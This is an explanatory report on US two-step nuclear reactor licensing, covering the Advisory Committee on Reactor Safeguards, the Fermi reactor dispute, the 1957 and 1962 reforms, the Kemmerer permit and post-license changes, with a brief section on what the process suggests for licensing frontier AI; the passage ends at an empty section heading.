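# Two-Step Reactor Licensing, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and What They Offer for Licensing Frontier AI

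## What is two-step reactor licensing?

Two-step licensing is how the United States has approved nearly all of its nuclear power reactors. A company first applies for a construction permit, which lets it build a reactor at a named site on the basis of a preliminary design. Later, usually during construction, it applies for an operating license, which lets it load fuel and run the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for civilian nuclear safety, decides both applications. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, whose text dates from August 2025, the country had 94 operating power reactors, and all but two had been licensed this way.

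In 1957 Congress also began requiring an independent committee of experts to review reactor applications and the agency to hold a public hearing. Reactors get this much scrutiny because of their physics.

### What makes a reactor dangerous

Much of a nuclear plant resembles a coal plant. Both boil water and use the steam to turn a turbine. In a reactor, the heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Each split also releases neutrons, small particles that split more atoms, so the process sustains itself. A reactor can't explode like a nuclear weapon. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017), which the agency uses to teach its staff, reactor fuel contains only about 3.5% to 5% uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits easily, and weapons need a far higher concentration.

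Fission splits atoms into radioactive fragments, called fission products, which build up in the fuel as the reactor runs. A reactor accident threatens people outside the plant mainly by letting these fragments escape.

Fission products also keep producing heat after a reactor shuts down. Operators can stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but they cannot stop the fission products already in the fuel from decaying and giving off heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power just after shutdown, while *Reactor Operation Summary*, part of a Department of Energy handbook, puts it at about 5%. A reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts would therefore still produce about 50 to 70 megawatts. If nothing carries the heat away, the core gets hotter until the fuel melts, according to *Calculation of Decay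 Heat*. Used fuel needs cooling even after workers have taken it out of the reactor.

American power reactors use water for cooling, so the accident that follows most directly is a loss-of-coolant accident. The NRC's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA)* defines this as a breach that lets cooling water escape faster than the plant can replace it. The core then heats up, and the metal tubes around the fuel may melt and release radioactive material.

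Designers put three barriers between the fission products and the public. Metal tubes, called cladding, hold the fuel pellets and retain most of the fission products. The reactor coolant system, a steel vessel and its piping, surrounds them and normally holds whatever leaks through the cladding. The containment building encloses both, and the NRC describes it as the final barrier if the other two fail. The barriers do not fail independently, so an escape does not require three unrelated failures. A loss-of-coolant accident begins with a hole in the coolant system, and if emergency cooling does not work, the heat goes on to destroy the cladding, leaving only the containment.

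The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 followed much of this path. About half the core of the plant's second reactor melted. But the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous forms of radiation, according to the NRC's *Our History*.

These hazards also help explain why it makes sense to license a reactor in two steps. A plant under construction holds no fission products, so the radiation hazard begins only when the reactor starts to run. This makes the point just before fuel loading a natural time for a check. By then, though, the builder has fixed much of what determines how bad an accident could be, including the number of people living nearby, the ground under the plant, and the strength of the containment. A regulator who looked only at the finished plant could object to these things but could hardly change them. The construction permit lets the regulator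 review them earlier, while the plans are still easy to change.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

In 1946 Congress created a near-total government monopoly over atomic energy and put the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of it, according to the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the monopoly on technical data and allowed private companies to own and run reactors for the first time, provided that they held a license. According to the NRC, the Act also required the AEC to continue the weapons program, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from its radiation. The same commissioners therefore had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe enough.

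This arrangement lasted two decades. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules were too weak on reactor safety, siting, radiation standards and the environment. The agency was trying to protect the public without imposing requirements that might stunt a new industry, which the NRC now calls "a difficult goal to achieve." By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the AEC that year. It gave the promotional work to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and the regulatory work to the new NRC, which opened on January 19, 1975, and kept the two-step procedure.

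### The two steps and the four bodies that act on them

At the first step, the applicant submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which is its technical case that the plant will be safe, along with an environmental report and financial information. If the design and site satisfy the agency, it issues a construction permit and the applicant may start building. Engineers finish the design during construction, according to the NRC's public brochure *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The applicant then submits a final safety analysis report, which covers the completed design, the plant's operating limits, its expected response to accidents and the emergency plans. If this report also satisfies the agency, it issues the operating license. The agency must make different findings at each step, and it leaves some questions open at the construction permit to settle at the operating license.

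Four bodies take part, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* sets out what each one does.

- The agency's staff checks the application against the regulations and writes up its conclusions in a safety evaluation report.
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts from outside the agency, reviews the application for itself and sends its advice to the Commission in a letter.
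- A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical members, conducts the hearing, where members of the public may make statements or ask to join as full parties.
- The Commission, whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, sets policy and can review what the board decides.

People use "the Commission" to mean both the whole agency and the five people who head it. Below, "the Commission" means the five members and "the NRC" means the agency.

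The four have different powers. The ACRS only advises, so it cannot grant a license or block one. The staff does most of the technical work, but according to the NRC it is also a party in almost every licensing board hearing. In a dispute, the board hears the staff on the same footing as the applicant and any opponents, then makes its own decision. Under the traditional procedure, the law requires a hearing before a construction permit is issued, even if nobody objects. An operating license gets a hearing only if somebody with an interest in the outcome asks for one and qualifies.

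An operating license typically lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. After licensing, the NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and can order a shutdown if safety is inadequate. By the NRC's figures, inspection and assessment took about 5,960 hours per reactor in fiscal year 2024. The company that holds the license remains primarily responsible for safety.

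### How many plants went through it

The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* is the fullest official tally. As of September 2024, it lists 177 construction permits and 132 full-power operating licenses under the two-step rules, though its yearly entries for operating licenses add up to 133. The agencies issued 149 of the permits in the twelve years from 1967 to 1978, with peaks of 23 in both 1968 and 1974. The table lists two more in 1979 and none after that.

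By the end of 1974, the AEC, which was still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, had issued 129 of the 177 construction permits and slightly under half of the operating licenses. These counts imply that at least twenty or so plants got their construction permit from the AEC and their operating license from the NRC. For those plants, the second review came later and from an agency that did not also promote nuclear power.

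The gap between the two steps, and so between a preliminary design and a finished plant, could be very long. Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee, is an extreme case. The NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Reactor Operating Licenses* gives 2015 as the year of its operating license. The last construction permit in the historical table dates from 1979, so at least 36 years must have passed between the plant's two licenses.

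Roughly 45 permits, about a quarter of the total, never led to a full-power operating license. In a July 2009 edition of its brochure, the NRC counted 126 operating licenses, a figure that may be older than the edition, and about 100 more plants that had begun licensing but not completed it "for various reasons." These should not all be counted as rejections, because a company can withdraw an application or abandon a half-built plant for reasons unrelated to the regulator. The counts do not separate such cases from those in which the review itself stopped a project or made it too expensive.

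The newest official count of operating U.S. reactors is in the Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry*, which lists 94 reactors at 54 plants in 28 states as of March 2026. Their average age is about 44 years. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* gives 95 because it includes the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had regained operational status in 2025 but had not yet restarted.

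Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the two exceptions to the two-step rule. Each holds a combined license, a single license to build and then operate a reactor, which the NRC introduced in 1989. The NRC had issued 14 combined licenses by September 2024, but only the two Vogtle units had begun operating. Applicants have had a third route since April 2026, when new regulations called Part 53 took effect (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, 2026).

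In February 2025 the NRC counted about 80 different designs among the 94 operating reactors. American utilities did not buy a standard design, so reviewers mostly judged plants individually, each on its own site, and could apply only part of what they learned from one to the next.

### Why people who want to regulate AI study it

Some people want governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and reactor licensing is an example they can study. A developer makes such a model in a training run, which computes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. Training comes before deployment, which is the model's use inside or outside the company, much as construction comes before operation. This suggests two points at which a regulator could ask for evidence. The reactor program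 also left decades of records on how government engineers, outside experts and members of the public examined private companies' safety claims. The comparison is weakest between the two steps. An unfueled reactor holds no fission products and cannot leave its site, but once training ends, the developer has working weights that a thief could copy before anyone has applied for the second license.

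## Why did Congress require an expert committee and a public hearing?

In 1957 Congress made the expert committee's review compulsory, made its reports public, and added a public hearing, largely because of a dispute over one reactor near Detroit. The AEC had set up the committee in 1947 to check the government's own reactors, and for years it had worked in private.

### The committee before 1957

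In June 1947 the AEC, which then owned and ran every reactor in the country, asked a group of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, to judge how dangerous its designs were. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the committee for six years. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC, quotes Teller on why the AEC needed it. Makers of cars and airplanes had learned from their accidents, he said, but one reactor accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper."

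The committee, which Teller's friends called the "Committee for Reactor Prevention," asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. Members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If they could, they judged the analysis inadequate. One engineer on the committee thought safeguards should come from operating experience, which hardly existed yet, and he resigned after the first meeting.

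In late 1950 the AEC added an Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, which considered factors such as nearby population, property values, water and earthquakes. According to the NRC's *ACRS History*, the AEC merged the two committees into the ACRS in July 1953 because their responsibilities had become closely related.

The members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) worked part-time, and the 1954 Act soon gave them private companies' reactors to review as well as the government's. The ACRS met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, while its predecessor had met only twenty times in six years. The AEC therefore created a full-time staff in April 1955 to evaluate reactor hazards. The commissioners wanted only technical advice from the committee. Mazuzan and Walker explain that the commissioners kept for themselves the question of how to weigh safety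 against the rest of the reactor program. That question became a public one in 1956.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, applied for a construction permit for a 100-megawatt reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles south of Detroit. The reactor, to be named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder, which does not slow its neutrons down and makes at least as much new fuel, in the form of plutonium, as it uses. Liquid sodium would cool it, and sodium can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

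The AEC's experience with fast breeders came mainly from Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, a small reactor in Idaho that produced 1.7 megawatts of electricity. On November 29, 1955, part of its core melted during an experiment. Under some conditions, its chain reaction had sped up as the core got hotter. Designers want the reaction to slow down as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly regulates itself. Later analysis pointed to fuel rods that had bowed in the heat, but in June 1956 the ACRS did not think anyone had clearly established the cause.

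The committee met on June 3, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its conclusions to the AEC's general manager three days later. Members had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at the site, but they wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure that the company could run it there without danger to the public. They wanted a clear demonstration that the design could not have the Idaho reactor's instability, and evidence that the containment would hold if the core melted and pieces of it fell together, which could suddenly restart the chain reaction.

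In the letter, the committee also criticized the AEC's own research. It doubted that the company could get enough evidence by the time it planned to apply for an operating license unless the AEC did more experiments, and it would not promise that even these would be enough. It urged the AEC to put more effort into a larger breeder planned for Idaho and, if other tests left doubts about the containment, to make that reactor a true prototype of the one near Detroit.

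All the members agreed to the letter, though they differed on how easily research could answer their questions. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was one of the optimists. He expected experiments to settle the known problems, but he worried more about unforeseen ones. He argued that new technologies always surprise their designers, sometimes through apparently trivial details, and that the main purpose of a prototype is to reduce such surprises. Brooks did not know whether the AEC should issue the permit. He thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and let the commissioners decide what chance of an accident they would accept, given the importance of the program.

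### What the AEC did with the letter

On June 28, with the application still pending, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the same subcommittee while arguing for a larger research budget. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the group of senators and representatives that oversaw the AEC. The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed," but nobody had told it about the letter.

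Anderson asked for a copy. The AEC sent one on July 13 with a request to keep it "administratively confidential," and the Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. The commissioners saw it as internal advice on a decision they had not yet made. They feared publication would make advisers less candid, and that readers would misunderstand a letter that was only part of a long exchange between the committee, the staff and the company. These were reasonable grounds for confidentiality, but the AEC's licensing chief, Harold Price, had already given the company a copy in mid-June. When the commissioners learned of this in October, they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

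The AEC had a better defense of the permit itself. Its staff agreed with the ACRS that nobody could yet show the reactor was safe to run, but a construction permit would not allow the company to run it. The staff thought they had enough reason to expect research to solve the problems before the company needed an operating license. In July the company had amended its application and promised many of the tests the committee wanted. If the tests turned out badly, the AEC could refuse the operating license.

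On August 1 the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with the fifth member ill. Murray voted no after McCullough told him his own views had not changed since June. Harold Vance, who voted yes, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but he argued that waiting could delay a very important program. He had the word "conditional" added to the permit. The AEC issued it on August 4, four days before the groundbreaking.

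McCullough did not think the decision went against the committee's advice. A week after the vote, he wrote to the other members that the AEC had tied the permit to the research they wanted, and he called the result "temporarily a happy solution." The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. The AEC's procedure is harder to defend. Its rules allowed it to announce a proposed permit and give people time to ask for a hearing before issuing it, and the staff had earlier written that such notice would be useful. But the staff did not present this option to the commissioners, so the public could ask for a hearing only after the AEC had made its decision. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC's conduct in the case, including the long legal fight that followed, made it look overzealous in promoting nuclear power.

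### How the Joint Committee responded

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, after the secret English court. The technical doubts came from the AEC's own advisers, but safety was not Anderson's only motive. He had a long personal feud with Strauss, and 1956 was an election year. Democrats on the Joint Committee also wanted the government to build power reactors itself, and in July the House had narrowly rejected their bill to do so. Anderson urged Walter Reuther, the head of the United Auto Workers, to challenge the permit. On August 31, three unions asked for a hearing, the first such petition in the AEC's history.

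Anderson also had the Joint Committee's staff study whether to require a hearing on every application, publish every safety report, and separate regulation from the AEC's other work. The AEC opposed all three ideas. It expected hearings to cause delay, and its general counsel, William Mitchell, warned that Congress would find a hearing requirement hard to repeal even if it stopped being useful. He and Price also argued that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories.

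To head off a new law, the AEC began in December 1956 to publish a notice and a staff analysis before issuing a permit, and to allow fifteen days for anyone to ask for a hearing. Anderson wanted more, and in March 1957 he introduced a bill that would establish the ACRS in law, require it to review every power reactor, make its reports public, and require a hearing each time. He did not propose a separate regulator, because his staff's study had found the case for one less persuasive while the industry was so young.

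### Why the reforms came with accident insurance

Anderson then attached his proposals to the Price-Anderson bill, which would have the government cover part of the cost of a reactor accident. Reactor companies said they could not take on risks larger than private insurers would cover. Francis McCune, a General Electric executive, testified that without the bill his company would stop work on a large plant in Illinois. The AEC wanted the bill badly enough to accept Anderson's amendments, which it had opposed. Attaching the reforms to the bill also made them harder to sidetrack.

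The two subjects were also related in substance. For the insurance debate, the AEC had asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a major accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city. The resulting report, WASH-740, estimated that the worst case would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and about $7 billion in property damage. It called such an accident extremely unlikely. The few experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release from one reactor between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but the report warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

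The bill offered $500 million of government money for each accident and capped the companies' liability. Victims of a very large accident might therefore not recover all their losses, which gave the public a claim to know what the experts thought of each plant. Anderson also expected open procedures to help the industry by increasing public confidence in it. McCune and the insurance pools supported his amendments, and Mazuzan and Walker report no apparent opposition except from the AEC.

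### What the 1957 law required

President Eisenhower signed the bill on September 2, 1957, as *Public Law 85-256* (1957). Four of its provisions matter most here.

- Section 170 sets up the insurance. A large power plant had to carry as much private coverage as it could buy, and the government would pay up to $500 million per accident beyond that. The offer applied to licenses issued before August 1967.
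- Section 29 establishes the ACRS, with up to fifteen members whom the Commission appoints for four-year terms. They choose their own chairman and receive pay only for the days they work. They advise on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.
- Section 182b requires the ACRS to review every application to license a power reactor or a large test reactor. Its report goes into the record of the application and is open to the public, except for classified material.
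- Section 189a requires the AEC to hold a hearing on each of these applications after thirty days' notice, whether or not anyone asks for one.

Congress left the ACRS with no power to stop a reactor. Representative Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee who thought the insurance was a subsidy, proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor if the ACRS reported against it. The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. After 1957 the commissioners could still overrule the ACRS, but they had to do so publicly.

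### Complaints about the hearings, and the changes of 1962

Congress wrote the hearing requirement in a single sentence that did not say who should preside or how formal the hearing should be. The Joint Committee had hoped for a fairly informal event at which the staff and the company would explain a reactor's safety in plain language. The AEC instead ran something close to a trial, which one legal scholar called a "bad case of dueprocessitis." A hearing examiner presided, lawyers questioned witnesses, and the examiner could not discuss the case privately with the AEC's engineers.

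Apart from the Fermi case, no member of the public contested any reactor application between September 1957 and the summer of 1962. By the time of a hearing, the company and the staff had settled their differences. The examiners were lawyers with no training in reactor engineering, yet they had to decide whether the plant was safe. Because nobody came to oppose the plant, the examiners began questioning witnesses as if acting for the public.

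The hearings were short, and by February 1961 none had taken more than three days for a construction permit or eight for an operating license. The delays came between sessions. In 1960 the Yankee Atomic Electric Company submitted two amendments with several minor design changes after the ACRS had reported favorably on an operating license for its Massachusetts reactor. The staff testified that the amendments would not affect safety, but the examiner, Samuel Jensch, stopped the hearing until the ACRS had reviewed them, which caused a 45-day delay. The AEC had also decided that the 1957 law required a hearing on every amendment to a permit or license, though later in 1960 it began to let companies make minor changes without a hearing.

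By 1961 the AEC and the Joint Committee's staff both wanted changes, but they disagreed about what was wrong. The AEC thought there were too many hearings. It asked Congress to let it skip the hearing before an operating license if the reactor raised no important new safety question, and to stop requiring the ACRS to review every plant. It wanted to keep the examiners because it thought judging a case on the record took legal skill. The Joint Committee's staff thought the more serious problem was that nobody with technical training, apart from the overworked ACRS, checked the AEC staff's conclusions. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the Joint Committee's staff proposed a full-time board of two technical experts and one member experienced in running hearings. The president would appoint them, and the commissioners could not overturn their licensing decisions.

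Congress compromised in 1962. It kept the compulsory hearing for construction permits but required one for an operating license only if an interested party requested one. It also allowed the AEC to replace the single examiner with licensing boards that included technical experts. These boards were weaker than the one the Joint Committee's staff had proposed, because the AEC could still review their decisions.

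## How does a reactor get a construction permit and then an operating license?

A company can get a construction permit before it finishes the plant's design if it persuades the NRC that a plant of the kind it proposes could run safely at the chosen site. To get an operating license, it has to show that the plant it built is safe to run. The AEC rewrote the rule on construction permits in December 1962 and last amended it in July 1970. That text was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in June 2026.

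### Before the formal review

Companies usually start talking to the NRC's staff well before they apply. The NRC's *Pre-application Process* lists several ways to do this. A company can send a voluntary letter of intent that names the site and gives a rough schedule. It can send a white paper to get the staff's views on an unusual feature, or a topical report to have them review and approve a single important technical point in advance. It can also ask the staff to look over a draft application and judge whether it is ready. The NRC bills for this work from the first time a company asks for feedback.

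The NRC staff first checks only whether the application contains enough information to review. If it does, the NRC accepts it, which is called docketing, and begins the formal review. The agency then holds a public meeting near the site. It must also publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, once a week for four weeks. It cannot issue a license until four weeks after the last notice.

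### The review for a construction permit

In its preliminary safety analysis report, the company describes the design so far, the criteria the final design must meet, and the site's population, geology, weather and water. It also analyzes hypothetical accidents and explains how the plant would prevent or limit them. Separately, it must estimate how much radioactive material the plant would release in a normal year.

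If the plant is a light-water reactor (one cooled by ordinary water), the company must also compare its design with the Standard Review Plan, the NRC staff's published criteria for judging applications, and identify every difference. The company may depart from the plan, but it must explain how its alternative satisfies the regulations. The NRC has written separate interim guidance for other types of reactor.

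The staff sends the company written questions about anything it finds unclear or unconvincing, and the company answers them or revises the application. This can take many months. The staff then publishes its conclusions in a safety evaluation. While the safety review is under way, other reviewers study the plant's likely effects on the environment. They publish a draft environmental impact statement, invite comments from the public and other agencies, and answer those comments in the final version.

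The ACRS starts meeting with the company and the staff early in the review and sends its letter when it finishes. The mandatory hearing takes place after the staff finishes its work. If the Commission or a licensing board is satisfied after the hearing, the staff can issue the permit.

### What the NRC must find before construction

The test for a construction permit is in section 50.35 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.35. It assumes that many applicants will not yet have all the technical information. The NRC may still issue the permit if it makes four findings:

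- The company has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
- The company will supply any missing information in the final safety analysis report, and it is reasonable to leave that information until then.
- If any safety feature still needs research and development, the company has identified it and will carry out a program "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" about it.
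- There is reasonable assurance that the research will settle those questions by the latest date given in the application for finishing construction, and that the company can build and run the plant at the site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public."

A company can therefore start pouring concrete before anyone knows whether an important safety feature will work. It has to say what it doesn't know, explain how it will find out, and give the NRC good reason to expect an answer before the plant is finished. Whether the Fermi reactor might be unstable was one such question.

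The permit approves the safety of a particular part of the design only if the company asks for that approval and the NRC writes it into the permit. The company can therefore change most of the design during construction without giving up the permit, but the NRC may reject the changed design when the company applies for an operating license. The NRC can also require regular reports on how the research is going.

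At both steps, the license must also not harm national security or public health and safety, and the company must have the technical ability and the money to do the work. Utilities are exempt from the financial requirement at the second step.

### The Supreme Court on the two findings

The unions that challenged the Fermi permit argued that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation, and in 1960 a federal appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC had to consider whether the reactor would be safe to run before it let anyone build it. But this first finding could rest on incomplete information and concern only the "general type" of reactor, and the AEC could leave the definitive finding for the operating license.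 Brennan pointed out that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve problems that seemed insuperable during construction. The AEC had also followed the same procedure for all nine developmental power reactors to which it had given provisional permits, and the Joint Committee knew this and had never proposed changing it.

The AEC had said openly that "reasonable assurance" was a less demanding standard for a construction permit than for an operating license. Neither regulation defines the phrase, so how demanding it is depends heavily on the judgment of the people applying it.

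The unions also feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the company had spent heavily on the plant. The company and the government conceded that the AEC could not legally consider that spending when it decided whether to let the reactor run. The Court noted this concession in its answer to the unions, though it did not need to rule on the point to decide the case. The Court added that the company was building at its own risk and might never receive an operating license.

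Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, did not believe this would work in practice. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant," and no agency would want to be responsible for an expensive reactor that could not be used. In 1954, industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company could build a reactor and then be unable to run it, while Senator Hubert Humphrey feared that the AEC would feel obliged to license whatever a company had built. Douglas's objection is hard to test, because commissioners who felt this pressure could still write a decision that discussed only safety.

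### From the permit to full power

During construction, NRC inspectors check the work against the permit and the application. They need to do this as the work proceeds, because concrete and steel soon cover much of what they have to inspect. Meanwhile, the company finishes the design, completes any research it promised, and applies for the operating license. The application includes the final safety analysis report, plans for fire protection and security, and proposed operating limits called technical specifications.

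The staff and the ACRS then review the plant a second time, with a hearing if somebody eligible asks for one. The findings for this step are in 10 CFR 50.57. In the July 2026 text in the eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, the NRC must find that:

- the company has substantially completed the plant, in line with the permit, the application, the law and the regulations;
- the plant will operate in line with the application, the law and the regulations;
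- there is reasonable assurance that the company can run it without endangering the public and will follow the regulations;
- the company has the technical and financial qualifications, although an electric utility does not have to prove the financial part;
- the company has met the rules on accident insurance, which come from the Price-Anderson law;
- the license will not harm national security or public health and safety.

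Under section 50.35, the NRC must also find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety. So the second review covers both the design and the construction, because either could be flawed even if the other is sound.

A plant need only be "substantially completed," so the NRC can license one with unfinished items. The NRC must then add whatever conditions are needed to protect the public until the company finishes them.

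To get an operating license, a reactor must meet an extra standard if it differs significantly from the light-water designs licensed before 1997 or relies on innovative safety features. The company can meet this standard by demonstrating how each safety feature performs, showing that the features work acceptably together, and supplying enough data to check the computer models and other tools used in the safety analysis. Alternatively, it can rely on acceptable testing of a prototype plant. The rule does not list construction permits, so a company with a new kind of reactor can begin building before it has met the standard.

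The technical specifications become part of the license and bind the company after the review ends. They include safety limits on conditions, such as temperature or pressure, that could damage the barriers around the fission products. If a reactor exceeds one of these limits, the company must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. The specifications also state which equipment must be working while the reactor runs and which tests the company must perform on it.

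Once the company has its license, it loads the fuel and starts the chain reaction at very low power. Operators check that the core behaves as the designers predicted, then raise the power in stages, testing the plant as they go. A serious mistake early in this process would be less dangerous than one later, because a core that has run only briefly at low power contains far fewer fission products, and so produces much less decay heat, than one that has run at full power for months.

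This is also why the rules let a company ask, while a hearing is still going on, for permission to test the reactor at up to 1% of full power, and then for other operation short of full power. If an opponent objects, the presiding officer must first decide any disputed safety questions that bear on the operation the company wants. The procedure was stricter in 1961, when the Supreme Court described a rule that would have required the Fermi reactor to pass through several levels of power, with a public hearing at each. The current section of the rules contains no such requirement.

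### A recent example: Kemmerer

TerraPower is building a reactor near a coal plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like Fermi, it is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It will produce 345 megawatts of electricity, and for limited periods it will be able to produce 500 megawatts by using heat stored in molten salt. According to the NRC (2026), it is the first commercial non-light-water reactor the agency has approved for construction in more than 40 years.

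TerraPower applied in March 2024 on behalf of its subsidiary US SFR Owner, and the NRC accepted the application that May. In June the staff told the company to expect a final safety evaluation in August 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC gives TerraPower good news on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025) reported that by February 26, 2025, the staff had finished a draft of the evaluation a month early and had moved the target for the final version up to June 2026.

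In the summer, the NRC moved the date up another six months, to the end of 2025. Cowboy State Daily's *TerraPower's Kemmerer Nuclear Plant in Fast Lane With Accelerated Permit Review* (2025) quotes the agency crediting recent executive orders and the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up licensing. Political pressure therefore explains part of the speedup, but the staff was already ahead of schedule in February, before President Trump signed orders on nuclear licensing in May.

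The environmental review ran at the same time, with the draft statement dated June 20, 2025, and the final one October 23, according to Federal Register notices listed by FR Tracker. The notices also include an exemption on May 15. PolicyRisk's *NRC Greenlights Pre-Permit Work at Wyoming Nuclear Power Site* (2025) reports that the NRC agreed that month to let the company start some work unrelated to nuclear safety before it had a permit, including driving piles and setting foundations. This saves time if the permit comes through, but it also means that spending on the site can begin before the first safety finding, which is earlier than the point that worried Douglas.

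The staff issued its safety evaluation in December 2025, and on December 23 the NRC published notice of the mandatory hearing (PolicyRisk, *Nuclear Hearing Looms for Wyoming's Kemmerer Power Plant Permit*, 2025). Nobody was contesting the application by then, and the Commission handled the hearing itself instead of sending it to a licensing board. On March 4, 2026, the Commission found the staff's review adequate and authorized the permit. The staff issued the permit on March 9, almost exactly two years after TerraPower applied.

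The findings in the NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026) closely follow section 50.35. For example, the NRC found reasonable assurance that safety questions "will be satisfactorily resolved by the completion of construction." Although the design was still preliminary, the notice lists 14 entries for the company's application documents.

Construction had officially begun by April 24, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The published NRC permit gives August 30, 2030, as the earliest completion date and February 28, 2031, as the latest. If the company misses the later date, the permit expires, but under the rules in the eCFR, the NRC must grant a reasonable extension for good cause, which can include development problems with experimental designs.

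TerraPower still has most of the second step ahead of it. It must finish the design, resolve the remaining safety questions, and submit a final safety analysis report that meets the extra test for unusual reactors. The staff and the ACRS must then review the plant again, and opponents can again request a hearing. If the second review also takes two years, TerraPower will need to apply between about August 2028 and February 2029 to have its license when construction ends.

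Only then can it load fuel and begin testing. Wyoming DEQ's *COURTESY Public Notice of Approved Amendment to the WDEQ Industrial Siting Permit* puts full power in the fourth quarter of 2031, at least seven months after the latest completion date in the federal permit.

### Changes after the plant has its license

A plant may run for 60 years or more, and its owner will want to change many things in that time. The regulations let the owner make some changes without the NRC's approval and require approval for others. If every new valve needed approval, the agency would have to review an enormous number of trivial changes, but an owner free to change anything might eventually end up with a plant that bears little resemblance to the one the NRC approved.

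Under 10 CFR 50.59, an owner can change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC first, provided that the change does not require new technical specifications and passes a set of safety tests. The owner compares the change with the final safety analysis report, which it has to keep up to date. It needs approval if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of an equipment failure, that the report already covers;
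- make possible a new type of accident, or an equipment failure with a different result from those in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in fission products;
- replace a method of safety analysis that the report relies on with one that the rule does not allow.

Suppose an owner can no longer buy parts for the motor on an emergency cooling pump. It finds a newer motor that starts just as quickly, drives the pump at the same rate, survives the same heat and radiation, and puts no extra load on the backup power supply. If the owner evaluates the change and finds no other problem, it can install the motor without prior NRC approval. It must keep a written record of its reasoning and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years, and inspectors can check the evaluations.

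Suppose the same owner wants to run the reactor at 1,050 megawatts instead of 1,000. The license sets a maximum power, so the owner must apply for a license amendment even if it is confident that the plant can handle the increase. At higher power the core produces more decay heat after a shutdown, so emergency cooling that was adequate at 1,000 megawatts may not be adequate at 1,050. The owner has to redo the affected safety analyses, and the staff reviews them before deciding whether to grant the amendment.

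The public can ask for a hearing on an amendment, but the NRC can issue the amendment first and hold the hearing afterward if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration." This means the change would not significantly raise the probability or consequences of a known accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety.

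The weak point in section 50.59 is that the owner is the first to judge whether its own change needs a license amendment, and it saves time and money if it decides the change doesn't. Inspectors may discover a mistake only after the new equipment is in use. Requiring approval for every change would remove that risk, but would also take reviewers away from more dangerous problems and could discourage owners from replacing old equipment with better equipment.

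## How does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review a reactor?

The ACRS picks out what is new or unusual about a reactor, questions the company and the NRC's staff about it, and sends the Commission a public letter of advice. The advice isn't binding, but the staff usually follows it. Since May 2025 the government has been narrowing what the committee reviews.

### The committee's members and duties

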